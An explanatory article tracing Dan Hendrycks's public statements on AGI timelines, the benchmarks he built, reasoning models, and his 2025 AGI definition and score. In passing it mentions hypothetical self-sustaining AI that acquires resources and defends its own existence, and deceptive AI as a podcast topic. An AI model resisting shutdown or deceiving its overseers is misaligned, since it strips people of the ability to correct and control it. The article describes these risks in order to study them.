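# Dan Hendrycks's AGI timelines and how his expectations changed

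## Who Dan Hendrycks is and what he said about timing before reasoning models

Dan Hendrycks is a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit working on large-scale risks from AI. He founded it after a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. Other researchers know him largely for his tests, including MMLU (2020), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH (2021), a collection of competition mathematics problems. He led the teams behind both, and AI companies went on to quote scores on them when they released new models. The wider public is more likely to know the one-sentence statement CAIS published in May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it. A 2023 Boston Globe profile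 by Scharfenberg, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, describes him as an evangelical turned computer scientist.

He has also advised companies that build the technology he warns about. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in November 2024 he took a similar post at Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. He held no equity in either and accepted token pay of $1 a year from xAI and $12 from Scale, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Earlier in 2024 he had played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Critics of the bill objected that he had invested in Gray Swan AI, a firm whose auditing tools the bill might have helped to sell, and he said he would divest. His company roles had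 ended by November 18, 2026, when the moderator of a New York Times panel introduced him as someone who had advised several AI companies until hours earlier, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.

Since 2021, Hendrycks has made several public remarks that bear on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. People disagree about which human should set the standard, and in 2025 Hendrycks helped write a definition that uses a well-educated adult. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI, or some other stated level of capability, will arrive.

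Much of the evidence that forecasters argue over comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Hendrycks's statements up to the middle of 2024 predate that release.

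### Four ways to put a date on AGI

A year that a forecaster mentions for AGI can mean at least four different things, though readers often treat any such year as the forecaster's timeline. A median estimate is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An outer limit is the latest date by which they expect it. A forecaster may also say that AGI is possible by some date, which commits them only to a chance worth taking seriously. Or the year may belong to a hypothetical of the form "if this happens, that will follow", whose condition the forecaster may think unlikely.

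A forecaster can truthfully give very different dates for AGI depending on the question. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2034 and a 95% chance by the end of 2050. Asked whether AGI could be here by 2028, she says yes. Asked for her median, she says 2034, and asked when she expects it at the latest, she says 2050. Three articles could now give her timelines up to 22 years apart, even though she hasn't changed her mind. If she added that AGI would come by 2030 if governments spent a trillion dollars on it, nobody could tell from that remark when she expects it, because she hasn't said how likely the spending is.

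The same problem makes it hard to track a change of view. If she gave her outer limit when asked in 2023 and a possible date when asked in 2025, the second date would be much earlier, and it would look as though her timeline had shortened sharply. To show that a forecaster's view has changed, we need two statements of the same kind about the same event.

### The list of 2021

Hendrycks made his earliest dated predictions in a 2021 comment on an online forum, while he was still a doctoral student. TIME opened its profile of him with one of them, that Musk would return to "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser, a role he had not foreseen.

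The line about Musk was one item in a year-by-year list, and most of the other items concerned what AI would be able to do. He wrote it under another user's post, in about half an hour and mostly for fun, and asked readers not to take any of the points too seriously. The main predictions about capabilities were these:

| Year | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Several rivals to Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model; research models that use browsers, terminals and mathematical software |
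| 2023 | Models that pass the multistate bar exam, and that generate images realistic enough to fool people across all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset; large pretrained models displacing older methods for making sequences of decisions |
| 2024 | About 40% accuracy on MATH for the best models; chatbots that diagnose better than nearly all doctors; human-level accuracy at classifying video |
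| 2025 | Models that compete with human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus; public models that answer nearly all Advanced Placement (AP) high-school questions; mostly automatic drafting of contracts; self-driving cars that still cannot handle every part of the United States |
| 2026 | AI so good with hacking tools that cyberattacks cause global instability |

The list ends at 2026 and does not include AGI. This is weak evidence that at the time he did not expect AGI by 2026, since he would probably have included it if he had. The omission doesn't show whether he expected it in 2030 or 2060.

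The list is more useful for showing how he thought progress would go. He expected it to be uneven, with AI handling exams and paperwork early but taking longer to master driving because of its many rare situations. He also thought that some abilities would seem to arrive suddenly. He compared this to speech recognition, which in his account began to "work" only once it had crossed a threshold of reliability. To use illustrative figures, a model that is right 80% of the time may be of little use for a task where 98% would be enough to build a product on, so steady improvement can look like a jump to users. He did not expect a shortage of training text to stop progress, because models could generate more data, including questions for themselves to answer.

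Several of the early items held up well. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, for instance. The clearest miss was on MATH, a benchmark Hendrycks had built himself. He predicted that by 2024 developers would be combining large models with some form of search for reasoning tasks, but that the best models would still solve only about 40% of the problems. Models passed 40% in 2022. He had a fair idea of the direction research would take but expected too little from it. One miss on a list he wrote quickly for fun is weak evidence, but it does show that he wasn't overestimating AI's progress in mathematics in 2021.

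### 2023: soon, perhaps, but no date

By 2023 Hendrycks was writing mainly about risk, and his remarks on timing became vaguer. In March of that year he argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) that competition between companies and between militaries would favour AI agents with undesirable traits. In the abstract, he takes for granted that AIs will "eventually surpass us in all domains", a phrase that gives no date.

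Hendrycks came closer to addressing timing in a long survey for a general audience, written with Mazeika and Woodside. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) responds to people who would rather wait to address AI risks until AI can do everything a human can. It says that human-level AI is not necessarily far off and that many top researchers expect it fairly soon. Elsewhere, the three write that they do not know when AI agents will be able to do any human job, but that it would be unwise to discount the possibility that it could be soon. Neither passage gives a year, and the stronger claim, that human-level AI will arrive fairly soon, is reported as the view of other researchers.

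Their historical argument has the same form. Hundreds of thousands of years separated the first humans from the agricultural revolution, thousands more passed before the industrial revolution, and the AI revolution is beginning only centuries after that. If the gaps keep shrinking, they suggested, a comparable amount of change might happen in an even shorter period. They added that they could neither be certain of this nor rule it out. That caution seems about right, since the argument rests on only three transitions, chosen with hindsight.

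In the survey, Hendrycks and colleagues imagined an AI that can do world-class AI research. Its owners could make 10,000 copies, each working 100 times faster than a person, and might then get many decades' worth of progress in a few months. At that speed, each copy would do 25 years of thinking in three months. This calculation leaves out work that can't be sped up in the same way, such as experiments that need weeks on scarce computer chips. It also covers only what happens after such an AI exists, so someone could accept it fully and still expect the first automated researcher in 2060.

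The survey of catastrophic risk runs to dozens of pages but gives no date for AGI, probably because its argument did not need one. Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed out that an AI would not have to match humans at everything to be dangerous. If it could hack computer systems or create bioweapons, it would pose a serious threat even if it couldn't iron a shirt. They also held that a failure to stop races between AI developers was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and a race can do harm well before anyone reaches AGI. The date of AGI matters less to someone with those views than to someone who thinks the danger begins when it arrives.

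### Twenty more years of work

Hendrycks came closest to giving a date in this period in TIME's September 2023 profile. TIME reported that he worked long hours because the threat seemed urgent to him, and that he comforted himself with the thought that he would have to work for at most another 20 years. By then, he predicted, either AI would have automated his job or he and everyone else would be dead.

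Twenty years from September 2023 is September 2043. The words "at most" make that date an outer limit, not Hendrycks's prediction of when AGI would arrive. He might have thought 2030 was more likely.

The 20-year limit is not enough to work out a median. Suppose "at most" meant 95% confidence, which is a guess, as the profile has no figure. If the chance of either outcome were the same in every year that began with neither having happened, it would be about 14% a year, and the median would fall in 2028. If the 95% were spread evenly over the 20 years, the median would be 2034. If the probability per year started at zero and rose in a straight line, the median would be 2038. Hendrycks gave none of these dates, but all three fit what he said, and they range from very short timelines by the standards of 2023 to fairly relaxed ones.

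The remark is also looser than a forecast of AGI, because it covers two outcomes. The first is close to AGI. Hendrycks's job consisted of research, running an organisation and explaining risks to policymakers, and an AI that could do all of that would have most of the abilities people associate with the term. The second need not involve AGI. An engineered pandemic, designed with the help of an AI that was good at biology and mediocre at everything else, would also end his career. So he could have held the 20-year view while giving AGI by 2043 a noticeably lower probability than the two outcomes together. The remark was gallows humour, paraphrased by a journalist, and he may not have chosen the number with much care. But someone who thought AGI was probably 50 years away, and who did not expect a catastrophe before then, would not have made the remark.

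According to the same profile, Hendrycks expected militaries to realise how much AI mattered for national security, and worried that without strong international coordination an arms race would follow. He predicted that such a race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. This is a hypothetical in the sense above, because it assumes that the race happens. The overall probability of catastrophe by this route would be 40% if the chance of a race were 50%, and 8% if it were 10%, but TIME didn't report an estimate of that chance from him. The 80% also doesn't imply a date, since it would be the same whether the race began in 2025 or in 2040.

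He continued to focus on arms races for the rest of that year. In October he recorded an interview for The Trajectory, *Avoiding an AGI Arms Race*, part of a series in which the host, Daniel Faggella, asks guests which futures after AGI they would prefer. The published description discusses those futures but gives no date for AGI. He also appeared twice in 2023 on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The episodes were *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* and, in November, *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Their chapter lists contain 26 topics in total, including corporate and military races, deceptive AI and open-source models. None of the topics is timelines, though he may have mentioned them in passing.

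## What he concluded from benchmarks and reasoning models

In September 2024, Hendrycks explained at length how he thought AI progress worked in an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. They almost certainly recorded it before OpenAI released o1 on September 12. Labenz thought they were recording the day after Hendrycks put out a demonstration of AI forecasting, which CAIS had posted on September 9. That would put the interview about two days before o1's release, making it a good baseline for judging how reasoning models changed Hendrycks's views.

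### Compute, data and a stalled score

Hendrycks attributed most AI progress to data and compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, rather than to algorithms. Nearly all leading language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017, and he thought seven years of attempts to improve on it had mostly failed. He thought the main exception was mixture of experts, a variant that runs only part of the network on each piece of text. He guessed that it made models perhaps 30% more efficient, which is small next to a tenfold increase in compute or data. He had also compared models with publicly released weights and found a correlation of roughly 95% between compute and benchmark performance.

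Labenz asked whether a large enough transformer from 2022 would reach AGI and go beyond it. Hendrycks doubted this would happen in practice. He expected developers to make a few changes to the training data and perhaps the objective, such as having models predict the next day instead of the next word. He did not give a date for AGI in this answer.

Hendrycks made one remark bearing on timing in the interview, about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that June in a widely read essay that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Hendrycks praised Aschenbrenner for setting out a worldview that combined very short timelines, an intelligence explosion and a large role for algorithmic progress, but said he believed some of this less than Aschenbrenner did. He may have doubted the date or only the reasons for it.

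The best MMLU scores had been stuck in the high 80s since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which seemed to count against Hendrycks's confidence in scaling. He agreed that models had not become much more generally capable since then, but said this was because nobody had trained a much larger one. By his figures, GPT-4 took around 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and no model had yet used more than 10^26. MATH scores had risen over the same period, but he attributed that to synthetic training data aimed at mathematics.

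Hendrycks thought it was too early to say that AI had hit a wall. He recalled that people had also mocked the idea of rapid progress after GPT-3, when companies were waiting for Nvidia's chips and building bigger supercomputers. He would count it as evidence of a wall if a model trained with ten times the compute disappointed. This is a fair argument, but the lack of such a test doesn't show that scaling will continue either. Hendrycks accepted this, saying that developers were running out of public text and that scaling might stop soon if synthetic data could not fill the gap. He also worried that China might invade Taiwan, which would cut off most of the West's supply of AI chips, and cited forecasts that put the chance of an invasion at around 30% this decade.

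### His forecasts from that month

Hendrycks made several short-term forecasts in the interview, and one more in a post on X about the forecasting demonstration. He stated some as expectations and others only as possibilities. One forecast was about Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard expert questions that CAIS and Scale AI were about to start collecting.

| Forecast | How he put it | What happened |
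|---|---|---|
| A new generation of larger models within six months | Expected | OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 |
| About 90% on MMLU from a model ten times larger | Tentatively expected | GPT-4.5 scored about 91%, but o1 had passed 90% first |
| Models beat MMLU and MATH | Expected, "maybe" within a year or two | o1 scored above 90% on MMLU and about 95% on MATH that same week |
| Reasoning becomes reliable enough that people stop disputing it | Plausible within a year, if larger models succeeded | Largely true in mathematics and programming, patchier elsewhere |
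| Gold medals in all the Olympiads in 2025 | "Very possible" | Gold in mathematics and informatics |
| First HLE scores between 0 and 10% | Expected | 2.7% to 8.5% for the first models tested |
| AI forecasters automate most prediction markets | Expected "soon" | Had not happened by the end of 2025 |

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI did the same at the informatics Olympiad in August. The physics, chemistry and biology Olympiads include laboratory exams, so a model that only reads and writes could not have won gold in all of them. Hendrycks had called it very possible but not certain. Because he gave no probability, the outcome can't show whether he was right.

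Hendrycks was most clearly wrong about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. CAIS's forecasting bot searched for news on a question and returned a probability. Hendrycks told Labenz that such bots were between 100 and 100,000 times faster and cheaper than prediction markets, with accuracy in the same range. His team had spent about an hour writing the bot's technical report, because he mainly wanted AI companies to notice the idea and build it into their products. Danny Halawi, the first author of an earlier University of California, Berkeley paper on AI forecasting, ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions and found it less accurate than the human crowd. Meanwhile, prediction markets grew enormously. Even a very accurate bot might not have replaced them, since many people trade for fun or profit.

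His forecasts about exams came true on time or early, but his forecast that depended on people handing a job over to AI did not. This matters when inferring a timeline from his record, because many definitions of AGI are based on what AI can do, while many of its expected effects depend on who adopts it.

### What he said once o1 was out

Hendrycks expected the MMLU and MATH benchmarks to last another year or two. A few days later, he told Reuters in *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024) that o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". Models had done little better than chance on MMLU and MATH when he published them, but he told Reuters, "They're now crushed."

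Hendrycks gave less weight to o1's poor performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. o1 got around 21% on one version, and some researchers took such results as a sign that language models lacked a basic part of intelligence. Hendrycks told Reuters that the visual format made ARC a poor fit for language models. He had told Labenz much the same, adding that the models also struggled with grids written out as text, and that he saw no need for a totally different approach. In December 2024 OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 76% on ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used far more compute, so he was right not to treat the puzzles as a fundamental barrier.

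Hendrycks did not put a date on AGI in these remarks, but he came closer in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile by a research fellowship programme that had funded his work. The profile mentions his post at Scale AI, so it dates from November 2024 or later. He said that AI had gone from barely doing arithmetic to a silver medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2024, and that capabilities could change very quickly. When the interviewer asked about his earlier talk of mass automation or human extinction within 20 years, he answered that mass automation by then "seems more likely than not".

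This is firmer than anything he had said about timing in 2023. His remark to TIME that year set an outer limit for either of two outcomes, automation or death. Here he gave automation alone a probability of more than half, so his median estimate for mass automation was no later than the mid-2040s. His median for AGI was presumably earlier, since companies would need time to put such systems to work across the economy, but it could still have been 2028 or 2040. The two remarks are compatible, so they don't show that reasoning models had shortened his timeline.

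### Did reasoning models prove him right about compute?

Developers train a reasoning model on problems whose answers they can check. The model writes out many long attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. After training, the model also uses more compute on each question. This change in training method produced a large jump in performance without, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a model ten times larger than GPT-4.

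GPT-4.5 allowed a rough comparison between the gains from more compute and those from reasoning training. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but it wasn't a reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI reported scores of 9% for GPT-4o, its main model before o1, 37% for GPT-4.5, and 87% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. More compute helped a good deal, as Hendrycks had expected, but reasoning training helped more, at least in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

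Hendrycks could not have foreseen this from his 95% correlation, because developers had trained the models behind it in broadly similar ways. When the training method hardly varies, compute will account for most of the differences between models, so the correlation was of little use for predicting what a new method might do.

Still, reasoning models fit other parts of his view. They kept the transformer, so his bet against new architectures held up. He had told Labenz there was more to gain from changing the objective or the data, and reasoning training changes both, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. He had also said that AI companies had little "secret sauce". In January 2025, four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, and published an account of how it worked.

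Compute also matters when a reasoning model answers a question. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that when several models' HLE answers were sorted by length, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling, up to about 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and then fell. The fall may only mean that models write most on the questions they find hardest. Overall, Hendrycks was right that compute would keep driving progress, but he underrated how much a new way of using it could add.

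### Humanity's Last Exam

On September 16, four days after o1 came out, CAIS and Scale AI invited the public to submit questions for a harder test. Hendrycks had told Labenz that in about 18 months he had gone from paying online crowdworkers for data to needing graduate students, then professors. Experts rarely have time to write hundreds of questions, so he decided to ask a very large number of them for one or two each.

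*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark in January 2025, with Hendrycks as a senior author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, attracted by the offer of authorship and a $500,000 prize pool. The final public set has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. The organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction and kept a private set to catch companies training on the public one.

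Contributors first had to try each question on leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one lucky guess was allowed on multiple choice. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who gradually cut them down.

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. DeepSeek's R1, tested only on the text questions, scored 8.5%. The scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions the models could answer, so Hendrycks's forecast of 0 to 10% was closer to a design target than a prediction about AI. OpenAI's o3-mini, released about a week after the exam, scored 13.4%. The models also often reported high confidence in wrong answers.

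Phan and a large team of coauthors wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. This proved a little optimistic for models working without tools. GPT-5 scored 25.3% that August, and the best models ended the year at around 40% without tools and about 50% with web search and code execution. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026 leaves out the forecast. Scores kept rising, and in February Anthropic reported 53% with tools for Claude Opus 4.6.

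A high score on HLE is meaningful only if the official answers are right. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research, reported that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with the published literature and were probably wrong (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, and they predict that it would be a solid.

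FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to stump the models and on a rule that reviewers need not check a full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. Arithmetic supports the first explanation. A test built from questions that models get wrong will collect mistakes even if its contributors are careful, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 2,100 would pass the filter, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers.

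The organisers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if they had counted every question to which a single reviewer objected. They argued that one reviewer could easily miss an old paper that settled the matter, and that some answers came from contributors' own laboratory work. They estimated disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set and announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Hendrycks had complained to Labenz about the unknown number of errors in GPQA, a rival benchmark. If 15% of HLE's official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a much higher score would suggest that a model had learned the wrong answers.

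### What a saturated exam can show about AGI

When models saturate a benchmark, they disprove claims that they could not do that kind of task. Their speed of improvement is also informative, as they went from near-random answers on MMLU to over 90% in about four years. But these scores are hard to translate into a date for AGI, because exams compare models with an unusual kind of human. Hendrycks estimated that a test-taker at the 95th percentile in each of MMLU's 57 subjects would score 90% overall. He recalled that crowdworkers scored between 30% and 40%. In September 2024, he guessed that models already did better on MMLU than any individual person.

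If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, a low score on HLE does not show that AGI is far away, because a well-educated adult would get almost every question wrong. A high score does not show that AGI is close either. Phan and colleagues warned that such a score would not by itself demonstrate AGI or the ability to do research independently, because the exam has only closed questions with known answers.

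Hendrycks had made a similar point to Labenz before anyone had submitted a question for HLE. He said a model that completed the exam would be something like a superintelligent oracle, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to pursue a goal through many steps and recover from its mistakes, as an agent must. He thought the models of the time were not very good at this, and he was already working on a separate benchmark for agents. A year later he put more weight on another ability that a fixed exam cannot test, continuing to learn after training ends.

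## His 2025 view that AGI could arrive this decade

Hendrycks made his clearest public statement about timing in a post on X on October 16, 2025. He wrote that AGI seemed unlikely within a year, "but it could easily this decade". The one-year claim is a forecast, but the claim about the decade only describes what is possible. Although "easily" makes it a strong claim, someone who put the chance at either 30% or 80% could have written it. "This decade" is also ambiguous, since people disagree about whether a decade ends with 2029 or 2030.

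### A definition with a score

The statement rests on a definition that Hendrycks had just helped write. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims companies make for language models. They agreed on what AGI means without committing to a shared date for its arrival.

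"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a model with all 100 counts as AGI. Models get no extra points for exceeding human level, so one that proved new theorems would earn the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5.

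| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
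| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In his post, Hendrycks gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, one point higher than in the paper. The difference means little because the paper describes tasks and gives examples but leaves the grading to people, whose judgements may lead to different totals.

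The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, including keeping a beat and mentally rotating shapes, so many university graduates would fall short. A forecast for a score of 100% should therefore be somewhat later than one for AI that matches a typical graduate.

### One breakthrough, then engineering

Language models stop learning when their training ends. A model can use what a user tells it as long as the conversation fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. But its network doesn't change, so nothing carries over to the next conversation unless it is stored outside the network. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience after training. The AGI Score counts this as long-term memory storage, and the sample tasks include recalling the name of someone the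 model met yesterday and applying a balance-sheet format from earlier in the week.

In late 2025, on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's podcast Stop the World, Hendrycks explained how he thought developers would reach AGI. He thought the main thing missing was one breakthrough in continual learning. He said it would probably come from within deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies current models, so researchers wouldn't need to start again with a different approach. After that, he expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps in a few years.

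Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argued for the engineering part in more detail. Adam Khoja co-wrote the definition, and Hendrycks gave substantial input to the article, though the opinions in it are Khoja's. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 44% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 71% in August 2025, against a human average of 89%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space it has seen, the scores rose from 39% to 60%.

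Khoja and Hiscott also suspected that many apparent failures of reasoning were failures of perception. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, pattern puzzles used in IQ testing, when they got a written description instead of a picture. An engineer found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles after he enlarged them without changing their logic. In 2024, Hendrycks had blamed poor ARC scores on the visual format, and these results support his explanation. The evidence was weaker for understanding how the physical world behaves. The best models barely beat guessing when asked whether the events in a video were physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott could only hope that general progress would help.

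There was less reason to think the breakthrough itself was close. Khoja and Hiscott called continual learning the most uncertain of the gaps, but thought it might need only an advance about as large as the first reasoning models. They noted that AI companies were now giving it a lot of attention and money. That helps, but researchers had already spent decades on neural networks' tendency to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Reasoning models are also only one precedent, and it is easy to choose an encouraging one after the fact.

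Henning, in *Continual Learning*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same scores. He argues that forecasters can extrapolate from an ability that is steadily improving, but an ability stuck at zero gives them no trend to extrapolate, so any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion. He is right about confident timelines, but GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, and 29 months later GPT-5 scored 7, 4 and 6 points for them. The comparison is imperfect, because developers in 2023 already knew how to train networks on images and sound, while in 2025 they had no equally proven method for continual learning.

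If the engineering takes three years after the breakthrough and the decade ends with 2030, AGI this decade requires the breakthrough by the end of 2027, a little over two years after Hendrycks's post. The probability of meeting that deadline was about 21% if the chance of a breakthrough was 10% a year, 47% if it was 25% a year, and 78% if it was 50% a year. These figures are only illustrations, and developers could improve on any of them by closing the other gaps while they waited. But they show that someone could accept his whole argument and still think AGI this decade was unlikely.

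### How much a zero should count

A model with no long-term memory loses 10 points on the AGI Score, and critics have doubted that this is enough. Hendrycks and his colleagues conceded that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. They also warned that a model scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Elsewhere they compared a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits badly with a score that lets strong abilities offset weak ones.

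Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed replacing the simple average with a family of averages:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ out of $n$, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. Low scores pull the result down more as $p$ falls, and at $p=0$ the result is the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati averaged the results for $p$ between −1 and 1 and got 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

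The idea is sensible, but the 24% depends heavily on a technical choice. Zeros break the formula for some values of $p$, so Fourati replaced them with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% of full marks, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%. Both replacements represent practically no long-term memory, so a measure that moves 12 points between them isn't reliable either.

These objections weaken the total more than they weaken Hendrycks's view on timing, which already treated continual learning as the main obstacle. They matter a great deal to anyone converting the score into a date. Hendrycks did not use this method, but as an illustration, we can draw a straight line through the two results. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, it would reach 95% around autumn 2028.

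The line doesn't show where the points came from. Ten of the 30 came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks. Of the 43 points it still lacked, 23 were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it had done no better than GPT-4. If memory storage stayed at zero, the total could not rise above 90%. A model would need at least half the marks for memory storage to reach 95%, and because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, their scores can't be used to predict when that will happen.

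### Dates that are not his forecasts

Khoja gave the most specific dates to come out of this work: a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Hendrycks helped draft the article, but it presents these figures as one author's estimate, so they should not be attributed to him. Hendrycks's view that AGI "could easily" arrive this decade is compatible with Khoja's probabilities, but also with much lower ones.

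Readers could misquote the ASPI podcast in a similar way. The "half chance" Hendrycks gave of capable AI agents within five years was part of a hypothetical. He also mentioned 2030 and 2035 to set a scene, not to predict dates.

He did call it plausible that a self-sustaining AI agent skilled at hacking would exist within five years. This too is a statement of possibility, and it is about self-sustaining AI rather than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define self-sustaining AI as a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence, and they say such systems could come before or after AGI.

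Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Its abstract states that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. As in his 2023 survey of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks reported other researchers' expectation there without attaching a year to it. The three proposed that rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A government could find that proposal persuasive whether it expected superintelligence in five years or twenty.

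### AGI, automated research and paid work

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguished AGI from what they called recursive AI, a system that can do all the work of developing better AI without human input. Few well-educated adults could do frontier AI research, so a model could qualify as AGI and still be unable to do it. A system that excelled at AI research but had no sense of rhythm would score below 100%, yet it could speed up AI development enormously. Anyone worried about a sudden jump to superintelligence therefore has more reason to watch for automated research than for a perfect AGI Score.

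Hendrycks and his co-authors also separated AGI from economic value. They objected to defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered, because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. They did not intend the score to predict how fast companies would automate jobs.

In the same month, CAIS and Scale AI released a separate test of this, the Remote Labor Index, made up of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and its automation rate is the share it completes to the standard a client would expect from a professional. The best agent in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) had an automation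 rate of 2.5%, or about one project in 40. GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by Hendrycks's measure at the time, so the two measures can give very different results.

That figure rose about sixfold in nine months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts Fable 5 at 15.8%. The earlier 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. CAIS had also paired the new models with better software for working as agents, so the models alone don't account for the increase.

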